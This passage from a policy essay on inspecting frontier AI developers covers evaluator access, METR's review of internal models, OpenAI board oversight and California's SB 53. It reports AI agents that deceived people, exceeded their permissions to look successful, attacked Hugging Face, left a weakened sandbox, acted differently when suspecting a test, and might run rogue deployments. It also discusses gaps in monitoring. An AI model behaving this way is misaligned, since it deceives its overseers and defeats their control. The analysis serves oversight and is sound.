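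### Letting an inspector run the tests

An inspector may still need to run tests that the developer didn't think of or didn't want to run. Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 paper describes three levels of access for private evaluators that would suit an inspector equally well.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the output, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
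| 2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | White-box: full access to internals, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels correspond to the paper's reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Its phrase "best practice" matches the lowest level.

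For Mythos 5.2, black-box access would let an inspector repeat the sandbox test with more realistic scenarios and count how often the model wrote down a suspicion. It would not let the inspector check the 43 per cent figure, which came from the model's internal activity. White-box access would, and it would also let the inspector retrain copies of the model, as the o3 researchers did, to see whose wishes the model follows.

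More access brings more risk. Someone with access to a version of the model that never refuses could use it to help with a cyberattack, and details of the safeguards would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work with the model's internals through an API, so that they never hold the weights. They also suggest accounts that expire automatically and a log of everything an evaluator opens. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a release. The inspector could reduce the burden by keeping a standard set of tests ready and working through one contact at the company.

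### The file behind a bank's risk model

Bank examiners already have a similar file, the record of a bank's independent checks on its risk models. The 2011 guidance on those checks also asked banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it might fail.

| Part of the file | A bank's risk model | An evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
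| Design | What the model estimates and what it assumes | What behaviour the test measures and in which settings |
| Independent challenge | Criticism from staff who didn't build the model | Criticism from staff who trained neither the model nor its grader |
| Comparison | Results from another model on the same positions | Results from another grader on the same transcripts |
| Outcomes | Actual losses set against the estimates | Behaviour in real use set against the test results |
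| Known weaknesses | Open problems and limits on use | Tests dropped, suspicion of testing, unresolved objections |

The file is useful only if someone reads it, as JPMorgan's value-at-risk model showed. But an examiner who opens it can find the method, the criticism and the results together, instead of working backwards from a single number.

AI developers have the most trouble with the outcomes row. A bank can backtest its risk model fairly quickly because a trading desk produces a new profit or loss every day. Anthropic's "low" rating concerns catastrophes, and a year without one is the most likely outcome whether the annual chance is 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, so such a year provides very little evidence about whether the rating was right. The company can check the 3.1 per cent figure more easily, by counting how often the model exceeds its permissions in ordinary work. Unlike a loan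 portfolio, however, a model may behave differently when it notices that it is being examined.

### Whether access gives false assurance

Critics could argue that inspectors would make this worse. The public might trust a "low" rating more because an official had seen the tests, even if the official had no better way than Anthropic of knowing how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before release is necessary but argues that it can't be the main form of control. It would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents well and renewing permission regularly.

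The objection about false assurance is right for an inspector who receives only a summary, because that inspector would lend official authority to the company's figures without adding any information. It is much weaker for an inspector who can read the transcripts and run tests. Keeping officials away would not remove the false assurance, since developers publish their ratings anyway and the public would have even less reason to doubt them.

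As a safeguard, inspectors could decline to endorse a rating and instead report that Mythos 5.2 left a weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, and that nobody has yet measured how much its suspicion of being tested contributed to the difference. They could also agree with the developer that a bad result may delay a release but a good one is never enough to approve it. Developers would object, with some justification, that they could then never pass by testing alone. They would need to offer other evidence, such as weeks of well-monitored use by a small group.

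## Models used only inside the company: METR's review of four developers

Developers often get their first evidence of how a model behaves in real work by letting their own staff use it, which has its own risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more visibility and control.

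OpenAI seems to have handled this fairly well, but outsiders can judge that only because it published an account. Customers didn't have access to the model, so they couldn't have noticed the failures.

### Why an unreleased model can be dangerous

An internal model may have permission to change the software on its developer's servers, which a public chatbot can't do. Kwon and Casper also describe arrangements in which one model decides which other models to call on, and several work together with little human oversight. A mistake by one model could then affect a lot of work before anyone looks at it.

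An internal model can also pass its faults on to its successor. If it writes an automatic grader for the next model's training and the grader has a loophole, the next model may learn to exploit it. If the internal model also helped write the tests, they may overlook the same loophole, and customers would eventually use a model with a flaw nobody intended. Dario Amodei has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026.

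*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies developing them. There were clear examples by the following year. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science before OpenAI released the model. Mathematicians had made no progress on any of these problems for at least a decade. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems.

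OpenAI chose to announce those results, but developers have less reason to publicise an internal model that does nothing impressive or behaves badly. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype "never intended for public release", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. The public learned of it only because of the attack.

### What four companies showed METR

METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, several months before it helped to investigate that attack. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly AI was progressing. The assessment covered 16 February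 to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May, about three months after the assessment began.

METR asked whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to act against their developers. It could test some of this itself but relied on the companies for much of it (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

| Question | Evidence METR gathered itself | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
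| Means: what could the agents do? | Results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff used agents |
| Motive: might they attempt something harmful? | Cheating in METR's own tests | Incidents, some reported privately, and the incentives that training created |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Tests of models without written reasoning, and a test of Anthropic's monitoring | How the models and monitoring systems worked, and statements about training |

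METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down.

The agents were good at large software projects where progress was easy to check, and weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

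The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July behaved as these findings described, exceeding their permissions to appear successful at hard tasks. Through its access, METR had revealed the general risk about two months before the attack, but it had no power to make OpenAI act on it. The assessment period had ended almost four months before the attack, and METR tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026.

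One of the report's more reassuring findings may already be out of date. METR thought monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that GPT-6 Astra can solve some fairly hard mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. An inspector would have to check again whether each major internal model can do this.

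### What METR had to take on trust

The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. That doesn't rule out accidents, such as the error that let Anthropic's reward code read the chain of thought. Someone with access to the training records could have checked for similar errors at all four companies.

METR also needed each company to identify its most capable model, which isn't always obvious. The best model at mathematics may be mediocre at long programming jobs, and a weaker model with wide permissions could do more damage than a more capable one. With a complete list of internal models, METR could have chosen which model to examine itself.

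METR came closest to checking a company's account directly when it tested monitoring. A METR researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic got past its monitoring of AI agents, though METR judged that current models would find this very hard. METR has since done a similar exercise at OpenAI. A written description of either system would probably have been less informative, because its writers could not have included weaknesses they had missed.

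Evidence on how much AI speeds up a developer's research is also hard to check from outside. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February argument about the risks from automated R&D relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey on how staff used models. A survey mostly captures what staff remember and believe, so an inspector could compare the answers with activity logs and with how long similar projects took a year earlier.

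### How the companies kept control of the details

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR used the approved material to write the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to veto the report. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

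The companies were still well protected, because any of them could have left the project without public notice any time before it approved the use of its information. If one had left because its results were embarrassing, readers would have had no reason to suspect that a company was missing from the report. Outsiders can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected these choices. A reader of the online version commented that the evaluator needs a good relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

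An inspector would need the comparisons that METR avoided. If one developer monitors 95 per cent of its agents' activity and another monitors 40 per cent, an industry-wide summary would hide the more urgent problem at the second. Still, the project showed that four competitors were willing to let the same outsider test their best internal models. It also gave METR a way to assess a company periodically, which METR considers much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at release.

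### Thirty days before release

The US government's main arrangement for seeing frontier models is tied to their release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

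Suppose a developer's staff start using a model on 1 January, and the company plans to give it to outside partners on 30 June. Officials would first see the model on 31 May, after five months of internal use. If the company then decided not to release the model, the 30-day period would never begin, even if the model went on writing code and running experiments for years. A developer could offer access sooner, but the order gives it no particular reason to.

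The order also covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, as judged by the director of the National Security Agency. A model could be exceptionally good at AI research, or at deceiving its users, and not qualify. Officials could hear about some internal models early, but only if a developer uses its option to ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. Even then, officials wouldn't learn which of the company's systems the model can reach from access to the model alone.

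The final framework may be broader than the order. The administration finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know which models it covered.

In practice, the administration has gone well beyond voluntary requests. On 12 June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable from public use, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these interventions amount to licensing. But both came when a model was reaching outside users. Strict control at that point could make the gap worse, because a developer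 can avoid or delay that control by keeping its best model for its own staff.

Other arrangements have similar limits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had earlier agreements for access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). These agreements would cover more companies but not necessarily more internal models.

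Kwon and Casper found the same problem in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Officials could request a developer's code, data and weights, but could enforce the law only once the developer released the system. The European Union requires a detailed report on a model when a company puts it on the market, but relies mainly on the company's general safety framework for internal models. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring quarterly summaries about internal use.

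Outside auditors might eventually fill part of the gap. Six companies, including the four in METR's assessment, agreed with the White House to hire them by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). But the pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

### A register of internal models

An inspector could most simply find out which internal models exist from a register that the developer keeps up to date and the inspector can open at any time. METR made a related recommendation in 2025, that the US government measure how far leading developers rely on AI and consider requiring reports of large training runs and deployments. A register would need roughly the following entries.

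| Entry | Contents | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Code name, date staff began using it, later changes, and whether it refuses harmful requests | Finding models that no outsider has tested |
| Users | Teams, automated systems and other models that call on it | Seeing how far a fault could spread |
| Permissions | What it can read, change or start, including training runs | Choosing which models to examine first |
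| Monitoring | Share of activity monitored in each system, and how quickly | Finding gaps |
| Computing power | Chip-hours spent training and running it each month | Judging the scale of use and whether the register is complete |
| Tests | Results so far, and a way for the inspector to run more | Checking the company's account |

The developer and the inspector would first have to agree on what belongs in the register. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as the use of a model that is already functioning and doing work for the company, rather than still in development. That definition is sensible for most purposes, but a register limited to models in operational use might have omitted the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, which was being tested. It would be safer to include any model that runs with software tools above a certain scale, whatever the purpose.

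The monitoring entry should not be a single percentage. Suppose an internal model takes 10 million actions a week: 9 million in a coding tool where a monitor reads everything, 800,000 on a research cluster where it reads a fifth, and 200,000 in an older system with no monitor. The overall share monitored is

(9,000,000 + 160,000 + 0) / 10,000,000 = 91.6%

This looks fairly good, but the 840,000 unmonitored actions are all on the research cluster and the older system. If those are the places where the model can launch training runs or change permissions, the company is monitoring the model's least dangerous activity best. Listing the figure for each system alongside the model's permissions there would make this clear.

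Comparing the register with the company's total chip-hours might reveal an unlisted training run, but it would probably miss the small rogue deployments that METR thought plausible. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident needed a quarter of a chip on average, they would have used 300 chips, or 3 per cent of a 10,000-chip cluster. Inspectors could easily attribute a difference that small to idle time or rounding.

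The inspector should be able to test the model in the form that staff use, with the same instructions and tools, because a version with customer safeguards might refuse requests that the internal version carries out. Tests alone would not have been enough for OpenAI's long-running model, whose failures appeared only in use, so the register should link each model to its incident records. For a model that changes every week, the inspector would also need to know which changes require a new test. Giving the model wider permissions should probably require one, even when the weights stay the same.

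### Is internal use just research?

Developers could object that internal use is ordinary research. Their staff may try hundreds of variants of a model in a month and abandon most of them within days. Registering every variant would waste researchers' time and leave the inspector sorting through entries about failed experiments. Other software companies don't have to tell the government which tools their engineers are testing, and lawmakers generally try to leave research alone. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

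The objection is a good reason to leave experimental variants off the register if they have no access to anything important. It doesn't work for a model that writes most of a company's code, because that use is a normal part of running the business. An exemption based on purpose would be very hard to police at a company whose main business is AI research, since almost anything there could count as research. A test based on permissions would be clearer. A model that answers questions on one researcher's computer could stay off the register, while one that can alter shared code or start a training run would go on it.

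This would still miss some cases, such as when a model with no permissions gives a researcher bad advice about how to train the next model and the researcher follows it. Registering every model that anyone consults would catch these cases in theory, but would bring back most of the burden the threshold was meant to avoid. I am inclined to accept the gap.

### Would a register reveal company strategy?

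Even without technical details, a register would be valuable to a competitor because it would show how many advanced models a company has, which are getting the most computing power, and roughly when the next release might come. The Congressional Research Service warned that holding sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Companies might also worry about the government itself. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and an official in such a dispute could misuse advance knowledge of the company's plans.

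Several precautions would reduce the risk of a leak. The register could use code names and leave out how the company built each model, since an inspector can judge permissions and monitoring without knowing the training method. It could also stay on the developer's computers, where inspectors would read it without taking a copy. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* similarly argues that developers can be more open about non-public models without sharing everything, though transparency sometimes conflicts with security.

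These precautions protect less against misuse by officials who are entitled to read the register. The law could forbid them to use it for anything except safety supervision and require a log of who opened each entry, so that a company could at least show a court who had read what. Some strategic information would still reach the government, because figures for computing power are useful to an inspector for the same reason they are useful to a rival. The inspector could see exact figures on site and send the government only broad ranges. Officials elsewhere could still tell from these that a company was relying heavily on a model nobody outside had tested.

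## Board papers and release decisions: OpenAI in 2022 and 2023

Besides knowing which models a developer has, an inspector will want to know why it released one and what the decision-makers knew. The fullest public evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and he returned within a week.

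A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time. Three of its six directors worked at the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent and relied on management for most of what they knew about the company. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from the board of directors, which reviewed models before release. This section calls it the safety panel to avoid confusion.

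### What the directors heard, and from whom

Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published a detailed account of Altman's dismissal in March 2025, taken from her book about him. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that account, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one.

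That doesn't establish why Altman said it. He could have misremembered, or treated a provisional view as an approval. An inspector wouldn't need to know why, because the directors had the wrong information either way.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before its release, without the panel's approval. Windows Central, drawing on the same account, reports that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting Altman attended. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

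OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned about it on Twitter, according to the New York Post's *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO*. She said the same under oath in testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, the Daily Journal reported. The trial concerned a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Shivon Zilis, another former director, who is close to Musk, also testified that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board first, according to California Insider.

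"The board" here must mean the outside directors, because Altman and Brockman, who were also directors, knew. Management may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since ChatGPT used a kind of model that outside developers could already use and OpenAI presented it as a research preview. A written rule on which releases the board must hear about would have left less to management's judgement.

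### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers did not think a new model needed to go to the safety panel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

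The same dispute appears in a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the independent directors before the dismissal. In October 2025, lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him about it under oath. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, so the memo provides little independent support for Murati's testimony.

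Public accounts also don't establish whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the panel. Murati testified that she made sure it did, according to AI Directory. Sutskever said he didn't know. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness to assume Altman had released the model without a safety review, but the question is not evidence that he did. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote as though the model had skipped the panel, and thought that choice "not crazy".

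An inspector could have answered the question quickly by checking the panel's minutes for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever made a similar point when he testified that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

### OpenAI's side

Altman said in May 2024 that he very significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI's main answer is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that their decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had removed him without a full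 inquiry or a chance to respond.

OpenAI published the summary but not the report (OODAloop, 2024). The summary covers the directors' motives and doesn't address the three enhancements, the India test or GPT-4 Turbo. Its finding is compatible with Toner's main complaint, that Altman made oversight difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" (Fortune, 2024). Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told them about a safety panel without believing any product was dangerous. Murati likewise described her criticism as "completely management related" (TechYes, 2026).

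OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's shift from a charity towards a business, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told the directors.

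The claim about ChatGPT has the best support, because two former directors have given much the same account. The claim about the three enhancements is plausible, but it depends on Hagey's sources, and the public has no document to check it against.

### Comparing what leaders hear with what staff record

Neither the board's papers from this period nor the panel's minutes appear to be public, so the table below is inferred from the accounts above.

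| Episode | What the board's papers would probably have shown | Working-level record to check | What an inspector would have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Three approvals, if anyone wrote the claim down | The panel's minutes | The panel had approved one |
| India test | Nothing | Microsoft's list of live tests, and the panel's approvals | A test was running without approval |
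| ChatGPT | Nothing before the launch | The product team's launch plan | A public launch was coming and the outside directors didn't know |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Probably nothing | The panel's minutes, and Kwon's own account | Whether the panel reviewed the model, and whether the lawyers had exempted it |

An inspector who read only the board's papers would have believed what the directors believed about the three enhancements. The contradiction would have appeared only in the reviewers' minutes. JPMorgan's problem was mostly that reports lost detail as people summarised them on their way up, but a false statement about an approval can reach the top with no detail lost.

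The general rule is to compare what leaders are told with what working-level staff recorded at the time. Financial auditors do this in both directions. In vouching, they pick an entry in the accounts and look for the invoice behind it, which tests whether the entry is true. In tracing, they pick an invoice and look for it in the accounts, which tests whether anything is missing. Vouching would have caught the claim about the three enhancements but not the omission of the India test or ChatGPT, because the board's papers probably contained no statement about them to check. To find those omissions, an inspector would have had to use tracing, starting from a list of launches and asking which ones the directors had heard about.

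Vouching takes little work. Suppose a year of board papers contains 60 statements that somebody approved, tested or fixed something, and six are wrong. If an inspector checks 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong statement is

1 − C(54, 20) / C(60, 20) ≈ 92%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Tracing takes longer because the working-level records are so much larger, and an inspector would do better to start with the most serious entries. At OpenAI in July 2026, for example, an inspector could have started from the agents' takeover of an internal system and checked what senior managers had heard about it before the cyber tests restarted.

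The comparison would also have been in time for GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. The directors presumably could have made the comparison themselves, since a company's directors generally have a right to inspect its records. But they had other jobs, and even before the dismissal they don't seem to have checked much. Sutskever's memo suggested several people for them to talk to, and he testified that he didn't know whether anyone had spoken to them.

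### The papers that exist in 2026

Developers now write down more about these decisions than OpenAI seems to have done in 2022. Some of the papers, such as Anthropic's August risk report, are partly public. The company should also have drafts of such a report, reviewers' comments and a decision under its safety framework, the policy that links levels of danger to required safeguards. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for autonomy, somebody presumably wrote a memo. An inspector would want to see whether an earlier draft reached a different conclusion.

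OpenAI has had a Safety and Security Committee independent of management since September 2024. Altman had led an earlier version of the committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the new committee's first chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and that D'Angelo was a member. The committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. But its members still depend on staff to tell them about safety problems, much as the directors did in 2022. The most useful committee records may be the packs members received before each meeting, which an inspector could check against the underlying test results.

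Internal auditors report directly to a company's board, so a chief executive has less opportunity to filter what they find. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes audits at three levels. Model-level audits check the model's behaviour, system-level audits check safeguards such as monitoring and access controls, and governance-level audits check who may approve a release, how staff escalate a concern and who can override a decision. Governance-level audits are the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, because decision rules change less often than models. They are also the most likely to have caught the problem with the three enhancements.

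In December 2025 there was little evidence that anyone was carrying out such audits at frontier developers. Outside assurance mostly consisted of security certificates and specific tests of models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages serious risks adequately, but it does not specify who does the work. Auditors may also find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company that its founders still lead.

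In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to examine governance records and safety decision-making and to interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance, which differ partly in how much the auditor relies on the company's own statements. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Comparing records is limited too, because the panel's minutes, though better evidence than the chief executive's summary of them, also come from inside the company.

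The records of staff dissent are the least organised. OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline in 2024, as part of the changes it announced with the WilmerHale summary. A hotline suits someone who suspects wrongdoing, but a researcher who only thinks a test was too easy is unlikely to call it. Sutskever put his dissent in a memo, which he sent as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. An inspector who asked only for official papers might never have learned of it.

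### What a decision record should contain

A feature can be described as "approved" even when the conditions of its approval were not met. Suppose a safety panel agrees to a new feature on condition that monitoring covers 90 per cent of its use at launch. The engineers reach 60 per cent and launch anyway. The chief executive can still tell the board that the panel approved the feature, and the statement would be largely true. A decision record needs enough detail to show that the condition was not met.

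| Entry | Contents | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | The tests and reports the panel read, with the exact version of the model and the dates | Whether important results existed that the panel never saw |
| Conditions set | What must be true before or after release, who is responsible and by when | Whether staff met each condition before launch |
| Exceptions granted | Any review or safeguard the company waived, the reason, and whose advice it relied on | Whether the adviser gave that advice |
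| Objections | Who disagreed and why, in their own words, and the reply | Whether the board heard about the disagreement |
| Signatures | Who decided, when, and what authority they had | Whether the right people decided before the release and not afterwards |

The entry for exceptions would have mattered most for GPT-4 Turbo. Reviewing a model produces documents, but a decision that no review is necessary may be recorded only as a remark in a chat. If the lawyers believed that the approval for GPT-4 also covered GPT-4 Turbo, they could have said so in two signed sentences, and Murati would not have needed to compare two people's recollections.

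The record should also include decisions to withhold or postpone a model. An inspector who sees only approvals can't tell how often the panel refuses. An approval should lapse when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audit findings should carry explicit conditions and expire when those conditions no longer hold.

### Privilege, careful minutes and paperwork

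Lawyers would probably object first that many of these papers are privileged, meaning a court cannot normally force a company to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. The objection applies directly to GPT-4 Turbo, where the dispute was about what the general counsel had said.

Congress could let AI developers show privileged papers to an inspector without waiving privilege toward anyone else, as banks already can. Even without that change, privilege doesn't protect the facts underlying legal advice, so an inspector could ask whether the panel reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, and on what date, without seeing the advice itself. The greater danger is that a developer will copy a lawyer into all its safety discussions to claim privilege over them. Inspectors could insist on a separate decision record that contains no legal advice.

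Defensive writing is harder to prevent in minutes, as it is in near-miss records. Board minutes are often bland already, because lawyers expect an opponent to read them in court one day. If inspectors also read the safety panel's minutes, those may become equally bland, and the inspector would have two records that match but are uninformative.

Fixed entries help somewhat, because a panel member who signs "no objections" after objecting has made a specific false statement, whereas someone who writes vague minutes has not lied. Software logs, such as the time an engineer switched on a feature, are also harder to soften than minutes. An inspector could interview panel members privately about a few decisions each year and compare their answers with the record. Even so, some candour would probably be lost, and it would be a mistake to require minutes of every informal conversation between researchers,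 because they need to be able to discuss ideas that may be wrong.

The remaining objection is that decision papers show process, not risk. Newell raised it about the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank, and it may apply more strongly to AI. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner's deposition compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety panel's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Keeping a complete and honest record of a slapdash review would not make the review more reliable.

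This is true but incomplete. An inspector with a week to spend on a new model should spend most of it on test transcripts, but the decision record can show which transcripts mattered and which ones the panel never saw. The inspector can also use a mismatch between the two levels to judge how far to trust management's other statements, including those too technical or expensive to check. McCauley testified that the directors had developed "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. An inspector who read the panel's minutes from winter 2022 could have had the same doubts about a year before the dismissal, but would not have learned from them whether the two unapproved enhancements were dangerous.

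## Fixed reports or access on demand: California's SB 53

An inspector who wanted to read the minutes of OpenAI's safety panel would have had to know that the panel existed and ask for them. A legislature can instead decide in advance what developers must send the state, and when. California did this with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's first serious test was the July attack on Hugging Face, which state officials said fell below the reporting threshold.

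### What developers must send

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates. Confidential documents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

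| Document | Who owes it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public, minus redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All covered developers. Large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the model's release | The public, minus redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES staff who need to know |
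| Critical safety incident report | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, which may pass it to other authorities |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Each company must write and follow its own framework, which explains how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. A California Assembly analysis describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers manage catastrophic risks, which leaves them a lot of freedom over the content. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such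 as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

The summaries of internal use are the closest SB 53 comes to showing officials unreleased models, but they cover only whatever assessments the company has made. The law does not require a company to list its internal models or to say what they can access and who monitors them.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty section doesn't mention smaller developers. Nothing in the law lets Cal OES enter a company, interview its staff or demand the records behind a report. Mission Local reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the attack, but an investigation after the event doesn't give the state standing access to developers.

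Employees can supply some of what the forms leave out. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. These protections apply only to people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who restarts a test cluster might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported lawbreaking.

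### What has reached the state

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published one written for SB 53, and the system cards that developers already release can count as transparency reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for filing the confidential reports, but the state hasn't said how many it has received.

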